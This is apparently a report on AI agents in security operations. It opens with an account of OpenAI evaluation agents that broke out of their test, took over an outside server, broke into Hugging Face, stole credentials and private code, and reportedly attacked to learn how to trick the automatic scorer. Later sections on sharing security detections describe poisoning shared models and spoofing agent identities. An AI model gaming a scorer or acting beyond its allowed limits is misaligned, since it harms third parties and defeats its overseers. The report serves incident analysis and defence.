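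This is good evidence that the method can work on a live network. It doesn't show what share of attacks the system misses, or how precise it is, because Hugging Face has not said how many false alarms the system raises in an ordinary week.

Accounts differ on what went wrong next. According to noze, the security tools produced signals but nothing correlated them. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the software did combine them into a coherent picture of an attack, but did not raise the alert's severity or page on-call staff. Both accounts agree that the severity stayed too low. Hugging Face's disclosure says that correlation exposed the intrusion, which supports Hatagale on this point.

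The companies have not published the time of the alert or of the first human response. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th, and the agents had entered on Saturday. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". It would hardly have needed this change if weekend alerts had already been reaching someone promptly, so much of the delay was probably between the software raising an alert and a person seeing it. The delay can't have been longer than about 58 hours, the whole time the agents were inside, and it may have been much shorter.

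Faster paging would not have been enough on its own, because software that pages people only for high-severity alerts will page nobody if it rates a real intrusion as medium. Hugging Face says it improved detection as well as alerting, which may mean that it also fixed the severity rating.

OpenAI's timeline gives some idea of how much those hours mattered. The agents ran their first command on Saturday afternoon and gained administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together) less than 13 hours later. They downloaded private source code at 00:50 on Monday, nearly 33 hours after the first command. Cutting network access on Saturday evening might therefore have prevented most of the damage, and cutting it even on Sunday evening might have prevented the source code download. This assumes that the software had raised a usable alert by then.

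### Containment and clean-up

Some of Hugging Face's defences did not depend on alerts. Dubach reports that the company's access controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, although the agents did obtain one secret object containing 136 keys.

The agents had built a group of self-restarting programs across 11 servers, and they sent instructions through more than 100 single-use addresses on a public web service. Deleting the programs or blocking the addresses one by one would probably have failed. Cutting network access was a blunter measure, but it didn't require the team to find every program and address first.

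Hugging Face then closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised servers. According to SANS, it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because the agents had scattered test code that responders couldn't distinguish from real rootkits (malicious programs that hide themselves). Many of the rebuilt machines may have had nothing dangerous on them, but leaving a real rootkit in place would have been worse.

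The often-quoted figure of five datasets counts only the customer content that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed. Hugging Face first described this content as solutions to the test, then changed the wording to say that the names and files suggested a connection to the test. The agents also read an internal database and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it distributes.

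### Why the investigators switched models

Reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It has not published a comparison with human analysts or with another model.

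The team had first sent the work to hosted models, which refused much of it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The requests contained real attack commands and working exploit code, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's task was nominally log analysis, which the models in Campbell and colleagues' study never refused. But the contents of these logs made the task much more like malware analysis, which those models often refused.

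Hugging Face's disclosure says the model refusals came at the start of the log analysis, so they evidently slowed the investigation. Forlini writes that Hugging Face first tried to "fight the attack" with Anthropic's models, which could suggest that the refusals let the intruder stay longer, but there is no sign that they delayed detection or the decision to cut access.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running it on Hugging Face's own systems avoided the hosted providers' safeguards and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving those systems.

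The switch also affected how thoroughly the company could clean up. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their data, and by noze's account a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. GLM-5.2 helped to work out the encoding, which revealed the rest. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials from the simple search, an intruder could still have used many of the others. (It had also begun replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, which would have reduced this risk.)

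Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines before an incident. This is sound advice, but a hospital would find it harder to follow than a company that works with such models every day, and might have to pay a managed provider to keep one ready. Organisations could also arrange special access to a hosted model in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

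### What each company knew

The agents' outside base was an application on Modal, a cloud platform where customers run code. One of Modal's customers had left the application accessible without a password. OpenAI's report quotes Modal as saying that the platform itself was not compromised.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 7 July | Finds its test agents misusing internal systems, then resumes the tests | No known warning | No known warning |
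| 9 to 13 July | Unaware that its agents are attacking another company | Detects the intrusion and cuts access | No published evidence that it knew |
| 16 to 17 July | Learns of the breach and asks whether its own data was affected | Knows that AI agents attacked, but not whose | No published evidence that it knew |
| 19 July | Investigates an alert about its own systems | Still investigating | No published evidence that it knew |
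| 20 July | Finds the connection | Learns the source | No published evidence that it knew |
| 28 July | Gives further details of the attack | Has published its technical report | Has confirmed the agents' use of its service to reporters |

OpenAI had the earliest warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported scanning inside its research network. Staff traced this to the security evaluation and found agents passing messages through an internal software service, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after that service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, fixed the flaws they had found and let the evaluations resume two days later. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

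Pausing the evaluation on 27 June looks like an easy choice under the rule for acting before approval. A mistaken pause would have lost some research time, while continuing risked harm to other companies' systems. This is much easier to see in hindsight, but the staff already had evidence that the agents were working outside the intended limits.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from one of its internal stores. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, as did the entry into Hugging Face. The timing could be chance, but both companies were dealing with software that kept working through weekends.

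On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Its August report gives a narrower account, in which the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its evidence, which made the connection much firmer.

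OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face days earlier, as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July, which is probably right.

The companies' records also differ on when the agents gained full control of the base on Modal. Hugging Face's logs show the first command run with full control at 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI first confirms full control at 11:34. The earlier time seems more reliable because the logs came from the machine itself. In either case, the agents controlled the base for well over a day and a half before they entered Hugging Face.

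Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report largely agrees. METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They told Fortune that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. This explanation is better supported, and Hugging Face could hardly have reached it from its own logs.

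### Where faster sharing might have helped

Nobody can rerun the incident, so what follows is inference.

The most valuable warning would have come from OpenAI before 11 July. Its agents regained internet access on 8 July, about three days before they entered Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't know they were attacking anyone and couldn't have sent a warning without better monitoring. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads models' reasoning as they work, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is the company's own estimate, made after studying the attack closely. If the estimate is right, OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation and warned Hugging Face that the agents were looking for a way in.

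After a page, OpenAI's teams are now also expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. Under such a rule, the uncertainty in late June would have been a reason to stop. The rule still depends on somebody answering the page, and in August OpenAI was still developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody does.

Modal or its customer might have noticed the takeover on 9 July, but they might not have known whom to warn because the agents had not yet entered Hugging Face. Shutting down the application would have delayed the agents, but they had other ways of relaying traffic and might have found another base.

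After Hugging Face cut access on 13 July, no outside warning could have prevented its losses, but its evidence could still have helped OpenAI. The 16 July disclosure mentions indicators extracted by analysis agents but doesn't list any. When OpenAI got in touch the next day, Hugging Face may already have had the server name that later helped connect the two investigations. It had no obvious reason to discuss that evidence with a customer asking about its own data. If the two security teams had compared indicators on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the evaluation two days before its agents read those 956 secrets.

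## Sharing detections between organisations

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing indicators, which make up most of what organisations exchange. Organisations can also share descriptions of an intruder's behaviour, detection rules, answers to queries, or updates to a trained model. In the table, organisation A shares with organisation B, and the durations are rough estimates.

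| What A shares | What B gains | What A reveals | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| An indicator, such as the fake page's address | Something to block or search for at once | That somebody probably attacked A | Hours to weeks |
| A description of behaviour | A way to recognise the same method at a new address | How the intruder got in | Months or years |
| A detection rule | A search that A has already tested | What A can detect, and how to avoid it | Until the attacker's method or B's logs change |
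| The answer to a query | Current facts from A's logs | The answer, while B reveals what it is looking for | It describes only the moment of the query |
| A model update | Patterns from networks other than its own | Statistical traces of A's records | Weeks or months |

Indicators soon stop being useful because attackers can replace them easily. Moving a fake page to a new address takes minutes, and changing one byte of a file gives it a new fingerprint. Changing a working method takes more effort, so rules that detect methods last longer than addresses. A leaked rule is a greater risk, however, because an intruder who obtains it knows exactly what to avoid.

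Even a stale indicator can be useful. In the US intelligence community inspector general's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the Treasury's SOC said it received some information several weeks or months after the attackers were active. Blocking an address that late achieves little, but searching old logs for it might still reveal an intruder, since some go unnoticed for months.

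### From SOC A to SOC B

Suppose SOC A watches the company with the stolen password and wants to warn SOC B, which watches one of its suppliers.

1. A's software records the fake page's address in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that many security products can read. It leaves out the employee's name.
2. A adds a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) mark, which states how far B may pass the information on.
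3. A puts the record on a server that uses TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a standard for transporting such records. B's software regularly asks the server for anything new.
4. B checks the indicator against its own records before it blocks anything.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) has four labels. RED limits information to the people who received it. AMBER limits it to the recipient's organisation and any clients who need to know, and AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN allows sharing within the security community, and CLEAR sets no limit. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), marked its public review of the year's threats TLP:CLEAR.

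The mark does not physically prevent B from passing the information on. An agent could accidentally break an AMBER mark by looking up the address on a public website where other people can see recent searches.

For the local check, B can load the indicators into its SIEM and search past records for matches, as the Treasury does. If two employees visited the address just after receiving invoice emails, B has probably found two victims. If 300 employees visit it every week, it probably belongs to a service that B uses, and blocking it would cause an outage.

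An agent at B needs five things from A's record before it acts:

| Field | Example | Why the agent needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | SOC A's own investigation | To judge A's past accuracy and avoid counting one report twice |
| Confidence | 85 out of 100 | To distinguish a confirmed attack from a guess |
| Time | First seen on Tuesday at 09:10 | To search the right part of the logs |
| Expiry | The following Tuesday | To stop blocking an address that may have a new, innocent owner |
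| Evidence | A password typed into the page, then a foreign sign-in 20 minutes later | To check the claim and look for the same sequence |

A's confidence of 85 refers to the address. It isn't the probability that an employee of B who visited the page gave away a password, since many people close such a page without typing anything.

STIX makes both confidence and expiry optional, and an indicator without an expiry date stays valid indefinitely. The US Commerce Department told its inspectors that many of the indicators it received lacked enough context to show whether they were still relevant.

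The source may be missing too. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free US government service run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA removes contributors' identities from the indicators, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General, 2025). This encourages wary companies to contribute, but B can't check an anonymous contributor's record or tell whether two reports come from the same place. CISA partly compensates by giving every indicator an opinion score, which participants can use to filter out doubtful ones.

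### Mistaken and poisoned indicators

In December 2016, the US government published indicators from Russian intrusions. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, searched its computers and found that one laptop had connected to a listed address. The Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the electricity grid, then corrected the story because the laptop wasn't connected to the grid. It later reported that an employee had apparently triggered the alert by checking Yahoo email. The search had worked as intended, but the address also carried ordinary traffic, so an agent that isolated every computer with a match would have disconnected the laptop over what was apparently normal use.

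In 2010, an experiment by the security company Kaspersky showed how a false detection can spread. Kaspersky made 20 harmless files and set its scanner to flag ten of them as malicious. It uploaded the files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many companies' products and shares the results. Within about ten days, up to 14 other companies' products were flagging the same ten files. An agent that treated 15 matching verdicts as independent evidence would have been almost certain of an attack, although all the verdicts came from Kaspersky's deliberate false detections.

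A malicious member of a sharing group could do the same thing for a worse purpose. If it reported a payroll provider's address as hostile, any member that automatically blocked reported addresses might be unable to pay its staff. Honest errors are probably more common. In May 2023, for example, the Defense Intelligence Agency received information from another federal body that was too inaccurate to act on.

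Even a very accurate feed can contain many errors if it is large. AIS made nearly 5 million records available to all its participants in 2024, or about 13,500 a day. If 99% were correct, about 135 a day would be wrong, though most of those would not match anything in a given company's logs.

B can keep a list of addresses that no outside report can block, such as those of its payroll and identity services. It can also score each source by how often that source's indicators prove correct. The Treasury's SOC similarly accepts indicators only from sources with a proven record. But past accuracy doesn't protect B if an intruder takes over a trusted source, so B still needs the list.

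### Queries that leave the logs in place

Logs contain names, locations and working hours, so organisations are often unwilling to share them. In a federated query, B sends a question to the other members of a group. Each member runs it on its own logs and returns only the answer, such as how many accounts signed in from a certain address. B could learn within minutes that eight of 20 members had seen the address.

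By asking the question, B tells every member what it is investigating. An intruder inside one member's systems might see the question and change address.

Comparing two answers can also reveal what one person did. If 47 employees visited a page, and the count without the finance director is 46, then the finance director visited it. Refusing to report counts below ten wouldn't prevent this, and it would hide the single stolen account that B may be looking for. Members can instead record who asks what, limit repeated questions and have a person approve unusual ones.

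Analysts should treat a count of zero as cautiously as an agent's empty search, because a member whose routers send no logs will also report zero.

### Federated learning

Federated learning lets organisations train a shared detector without pooling their records:

1. A coordinator sends every member the same starting model.
2. Each member trains the model on its own records.
3. Each member returns the changed model, or only the changes, and keeps the records.
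4. The coordinator averages the results, giving more weight to members with more records, and sends out the new model for another round.

Suppose A has 8,000 sign-in records and B has 2,000. One number in the model, called a weight, controls how suspicious a sign-in from a new country looks, and it starts at 1.0. A's staff rarely travel, so A's training raises the weight to 1.5. B's consultants travel constantly, so B's training lowers it to 0.5. The new shared weight is

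(8,000 × 1.5 + 2,000 × 0.5) / 10,000 = 1.3.

In logistic regression, a common and simple kind of model, a weight of w multiplies the odds of an attack by eʷ. For a sign-in from a new country, B's own model would multiply the odds by about 1.6, but the shared model multiplies them by about 3.7. B benefits from the attacks that A has seen but gets more false alarms about its consultants. B could reduce these false alarms by training the shared model a little further on its own records.

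The method can work well when members are alike. *DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) used it to find hijacked smart-home devices and reported a detection rate of 95.6%, with no false alarms in a test in a real smart home. It trained a separate model for each type of device, so it combined what was learned from cameras only with what was learned from other cameras. Companies' networks differ much more. Xiao and colleagues didn't test federated learning, but they found that detectors did far worse on a computer other than the one that supplied the training data. Ndichu and colleagues list performance across different environments as a persistent gap in research on screening alerts.

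Members' updates can reveal information about their records even when the records themselves aren't shared. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, reconstructed training images and text from the kind of update that members send. In the two-member example, A knows that its own weight was 1.5 and the average was 1.3, so B's must have been (1.3 − 0.8 × 1.5) / 0.2 = 0.5, which suggests that B's staff travel a lot. Encryption can hide each update from the coordinator, but it can't prevent this calculation when there are only two members. With 50 members, A could work out only the average of the other 49. Members can also add random noise to their updates, though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

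A malicious member can damage the model for everyone. If B wanted the detector to ignore sign-ins from new countries, it could send a weight of −6, which would make the average weight 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−6) = 0. The coordinator could limit each member's change to 0.5 per round, which would bring the result back to 1.3, but B could push in the same direction every round. B could also raise its share of the average from 20% to 90% by claiming to have 72,000 records instead of 2,000.

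An attacker may not need to join the group to corrupt its shared model. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020), Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues used hijacked devices to add small amounts of attack traffic to the training data, so that honest members gradually trained the model to treat it as normal. Limiting the size of updates is a weak defence against this. Inspecting each member's update might help, but encrypting updates to protect privacy makes inspection harder.

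### Automated Indicator Sharing and its decline

AIS began in 2016. Its figures, which DHS OIG took from CISA's data, show how much the service depends on a few contributors:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

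The collapse in 2022 came after one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million records stopped taking part. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one security company, which supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million records, so the total probably counts the same records twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

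Some recipients also saw little or none of the tenfold rise. From 2023 to 2024, the number of records received through AIS fell by a third at the Justice Department and rose by about half at the Energy Department.

There is little evidence on the quality of the shared information. The inspectors sampled 34 records from the two years and judged the information timely, which is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's experience of receiving information months late. They also asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, and they found AIS useful, but participants who don't find it useful may not have replied.

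CISA has acknowledged that security teams now value "context, precision, and tailored insights over volume and velocity alone", and it plans to make AIS part of a broader platform. Recipients complained to the agency less about the number of indicators than about the difficulty of picking out those relevant to their industry.

### The US law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information with each other or with the government. It shields them from liability and antitrust claims for the activities it covers and exempts what they share from disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). In return, companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat. The Act doesn't specifically address AI, so companies must work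 out how it applies to an agent that shares detections without being asked.

The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* A later extension ran to 30 September, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported another to 11 December. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it again, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

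In November, 35 business groups asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of the cybersecurity information sharing law, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, identifies the main obstacle as Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long extension to include limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which he accuses of having threatened free speech.

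Expiry wouldn't shut down AIS, which the government was already developing under other powers before the Act. The Act would also still cover information that companies obtained under it before it expired. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies might share less, and even that the market for security services to other companies "may collapse". The second warning seems overstated, because the law has already lapsed several times and companies can still buy these services.

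### European cyber hubs and sector centres

The EU is building a public network for sharing detections. *Regulation (EU) 2025/38 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Solidarity Act, took effect in February 2025 and set up a European Cybersecurity Alert System. A country that chooses to join names a national cyber hub, which UKTIN's *National Cyber Hubs* describes as a single body acting under the state's authority. The hub collects and analyses information from public and private organisations. Cross-border hubs connect the national hubs.

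The network is still incomplete. In 2026 the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), an EU body, published its *Call for expression of interest on National Cyber Hubs*, which invites organisations to host new hubs or improve existing ones. In September the EU's Court of Auditors criticised the bloc's response to major incidents (Muncaster, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*, 2026).

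Hubs can also slow a warning down. If A and B are in different countries, the fake page's address might pass through A's national hub, a cross-border hub and B's national hub. Ten minutes of human review at each hub would add up to half an hour, slightly longer than the average breakout time. Automatic forwarding would be faster, but it would spread a mistaken indicator just as quickly.

Sector centres, usually called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), connect organisations in one industry. ENISA acknowledges three of them in its 2026 review, covering cars, aviation and internet domain registries. The main advantage of sector centres is relevance, since an attack on one airline is quite likely to interest another. Many AIS recipients preferred data tailored to their sector. But the US centre for state and local governments began charging membership fees after it lost federal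 funding, which may exclude the small towns that can least afford their own analysts.

### Why organisations hold back

The Justice Department told inspectors that some companies fear legal trouble, including antitrust claims, if they share threat information. The 2015 Act was meant to remove that fear. Yet participation in AIS fell by about two thirds between 2020 and 2024, while the Act was in force throughout, so legal protection is clearly not enough to keep organisations in a programme. (Some of them may have moved to commercial services, which CISA says now meet most organisations' needs.)

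Reputation is harder to protect by law. A company that shares an indicator may be admitting that it was attacked, and some companies expect that cooperating with law enforcement will hurt their business or attract regulators' scrutiny. On 7 December, the White House told regulators to look for ways to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Regulators would probably increase sharing more by promising not to use the information against companies than by encouraging them to share it.

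Secrecy is sometimes justified. If an organisation is quietly watching an intruder to find every account the intruder controls, a warning that reaches the intruder could ruin the investigation. Government agencies have a similar problem with classified sources, and they often remove the context that would make an indicator useful before they declassify it.

The most ordinary reason not to share is that the sender gains little. A's analyst spends an hour preparing a record, and other organisations get the benefit. Some federal agencies told CISA they were reluctant to spend staff time on this, and others doubted they had anything original to contribute. A security agent could reduce this work, because after an investigation it already has the times and evidence that B needs. Without better filtering, though, easier sharing would give B even more records to sort.

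It would help if B told A when it saw the same address. STIX has a type of record for this, called a sighting. A would then know which of its warnings were useful, and that the attack was continuing elsewhere.

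## Acting on another organisation's alert

Suppose SOC A, while cleaning up the stolen mailbox, finds that the intruder used it to send the fake sign-in page to a clerk at the supplier. The clerk replied that the page wouldn't load after they signed in, so the intruder probably has the clerk's password too. SOC B monitors the supplier, and A wants the clerk's account locked within minutes. A can warn B, but A has better evidence that the account is compromised, so the two might consider letting A's agent do more than warn.

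### Who decides and who executes

| Arrangement | Who decides on the action | Who carries it out | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | B, which may ignore the message | B | Automated Indicator Sharing, the US government service |
| Request | B's agent, which checks the request and answers it | B | Requests to hosting companies to remove fake pages |
| Authority granted in advance | A, for actions on an agreed list | B's software, on A's command | Internet providers that discard traffic when a customer tells them to |
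| Central control | A managed provider | The provider | Blackpoint Cyber's agent for Microsoft 365 and Google accounts |

A company that finds a copy of its sign-in page asks the hosting provider to remove it, and the host decides whether the complaint is justified. This is only partly comparable to an alert between SOCs, because the complaint goes to the host's abuse desk rather than to another SOC's agent.

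Internet providers authorise customers in advance to take one narrow kind of action. If an attacker floods a customer's server with traffic, the customer can send a routing message that makes the provider's routers discard everything addressed to that server. Nobody at the provider approves each message. The provider accepts such messages only for the customer's own addresses, so a customer who makes a mistake mainly disconnects itself.

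Managed providers go furthest in acting on behalf of other organisations. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent, generally available since July, that contains high-confidence threats to accounts by itself. Customers have chosen the provider and signed a contract with it, but A and B have made no such agreement with each other.

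As of December 2026, there is no public example of independent organisations letting their agents contain one another's systems.

One reason for this is that no single organisation has all the information needed for the decision. The earlier rule for acting before approval sets the probability threshold at C / (C + D), where C is the cost of a wrong action and D is the added loss from waiting. A's evidence helps to estimate the probability of an attack, but B knows much more about C and D. Suppose A is 80% sure about the clerk's account and D is $20,000, but A has no way of knowing C. If a wrong lock would cost $500, the threshold is about 2% and B should lock the account. If the clerk is the only person who can release the supplier's payroll that afternoon, C might be $100,000 and the threshold 83%, so B should check first.

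Granting authority in advance therefore makes most sense for actions that cause little disruption on any day, such as ending the clerk's sessions. For more disruptive actions, a request seems better, provided B's agent can answer in seconds.

### Four standards

Two of the relevant standards come from OASIS, a standards organisation. CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a format for sharing playbooks, and OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) is a language for response commands. The other two come from the AI industry. An agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools, such as a log search or an EDR product, and uses Agent2Agent (A2A) to give work to another agent.

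In the clerk's case, A's agent could send B's agent a request over A2A and attach a CACAO playbook for handling stolen passwords. B's agent could use MCP to search B's sign-in logs, then send an OpenC2 command to the software that controls accounts. If B let A's agent call the account-locking tool directly through MCP, B would be granting authority in advance, because none of B's agents would judge the request.

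| Question | CACAO | OpenC2 | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Optional signature | Signature recommended | Optional authorisation | Optional signature on the agent's description |
| Do they have the authority? | Left to the receiver | Assumed | Left to whoever runs the tool | Left to each agent |
| When does the action end? | Optional end date for the playbook | Never, unless the command sets a time | Depends on the tool | Left open |
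| Which of two conflicting orders wins? | Optional priority number, with no common scale | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| How can B undo it? | The playbook can include steps for this | "Cancel" and "restore" commands | Depends on the tool | Left open |

#### Playbooks and commands

OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, from November 2023, warns that most shared playbooks will need changes before they work in the receiver's systems. These changes make a faulty playbook harder to withdraw, because only its author can revoke it, and anyone else who changes it has to issue the result as a new playbook with a new identifier. If organisation A revokes a playbook that organisation B has already adapted, B's version stays valid unless B notices and withdraws it too. The format also lets the author estimate, from 0 to 100, how much the playbook might disrupt an organisation, but A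 can't estimate that well for B.

An OpenC2 command pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with a device or "deny" with a web address. The core language has no target for a user account, so locking one requires an extension. OASIS's 2024 draft of version 2.0 assumes that somebody has already detected the attack, decided to act and checked the sender's authority to give the command. The receiver can refuse with a standard "forbidden" reply. A command that sets no times starts at once and lasts indefinitely, which is a poor default for a command from another organisation. A command can also specify a one-hour block, so B could refuse any outside command without an end time.

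OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) calls the language "necessary but insufficient" for coordinated response, which fairly describes all four standards.

#### Requests between agents

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A July 2026 revision brought authorisation closer to the sign-in standards companies already use, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, adds that the protocol now requires a check on who issued an authorisation, to stop attackers from exploiting a mix-up between two issuers. This helps to establish who vouched for A's agent, but not whether the agent should be able to lock the clerk's account.

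A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. By April more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Their support doesn't mean that any SOC uses it to request containment. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and network address. An attacker could copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that requests go to the attacker. A signature exposes the change, but the receiver must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed the card (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

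A2A also lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorisation. If A's agent asks for the account to be locked and B's agent lacks the authority, B's agent can pause until an analyst answers. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, the protocol doesn't define what the analyst's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. But agents can't assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task. If B's analyst approves locking the clerk's account, A's agent can't treat that as permission to lock the finance director's.

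An A2A request also has no field for naming the action, which is a more awkward gap. B's agent has to work out from ordinary text that A wants an account locked, and attackers also use ordinary text to plant instructions. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the action. B would use the declaration only to narrow what A may do, since otherwise A could give itself more authority by declaring it. AGNTCY has published an example, but no such extension exists yet.

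Setting up agents' identities between organisations is also laborious. Usually, each organisation has to register its agents with every partner and look after a shared secret. In a group of 200 members with one agent each, that would take 39,800 registrations (200 × 199). A proposed internet standard would let an agent identify itself through a web address its organisation controls, without registering first. The standard is still a draft, but MCP already recommends it.

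### The Agentic SOC Alliance

On 22 July 2026, ExtraHop (2026), which sells network monitoring, launched the Agentic SOC Alliance to define a common design for SOCs that use autonomous agents. The other founding members were Armadin, AuthMind, Command Zero, CrowdStrike, Dropzone AI, Exaforce, Fig, Intezer, Kindo, LangChain, Prophet Security, ReversingLabs, TENEX.AI and Torq. By early December, NVIDIA, GuidePoint Security and World Wide Technology had joined the list on ExtraHop's *A Founding Member of the Agentic SOC Alliance*, bringing it from 15 to 18.

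The design has three layers. "Context" is a continuously updated map of a company's devices, accounts and connections. The "harness" is the software that runs the agents and enforces permissions, human approval and record-keeping. The "model" does the reasoning, and customers should be able to replace it without rebuilding the rest. ExtraHop argues that customers could then change models without establishing trust again from the beginning. This is only partly right, because a good harness would still limit what a new model can do, but the model might make more mistakes within those limits.

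In November the alliance set up nine working groups led by heads of security and coordinated by Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T. According to *Agentic SOC Alliance launches nine CISO-led groups* (Lagonsin, 2026), the alliance considers it unresolved how much authority agents should have, how to verify their actions and how they can work safely across many tools.

These are the right questions, but the alliance asks them about a single company's SOC that uses products from several vendors. Neither the launch announcement nor Lagonsin's report mentions agents acting in another organisation's systems. The members also have a commercial interest in the answers, because ExtraHop sells the kind of data that goes into the context layer and LangChain sells software for the harness. A common design could still help A and B indirectly. If both enforced permissions similarly, they could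 more easily agree on what A's agent may request.

### When 200 members make the same mistake

Suppose a sharing group has 200 members, and each member's agent wrongly blocks a legitimate service, such as a payroll provider, on 1 day in 1,000. On average, 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 agents make this mistake each day, or one every five days. If the mistakes are independent, five or more agents would make it on the same day only about once in 1,300 years.

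Now suppose the group uses one shared verdict, which is wrong equally often, and every member's agent acts on it automatically. The average is still 0.2 members a day, but now all 200 members block the service together on one day in 1,000, or about once in three years, and nothing goes wrong on the other days.

A group failure is worse than 200 separate ones because the members compete for help. If a managed provider has ten engineers and each repair takes one engineer two hours, a single affected client waits two hours. With 200 affected clients, the last repair finishes after 40 hours. If the members are hospitals in one region, they also can't send patients to each other.

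The average also hides the danger from anyone who checks the system's record. A group could rely on a shared verdict for two years, see no mistakes and conclude that sharing is safer than having 200 agents decide separately.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No AI agent caused the outage. The update contained data describing attack behaviour for CrowdStrike's software to look for. The software tried to read a 21st value when it had received only 20, and this crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had passed the update because of a separate fault.

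CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Somebody had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

Many customers had chosen to run an older version of the software so that others would find any faults first. That setting applied to new versions of the program but not to this kind of data, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. The company has since released such data in stages and given customers more control over when they receive it.

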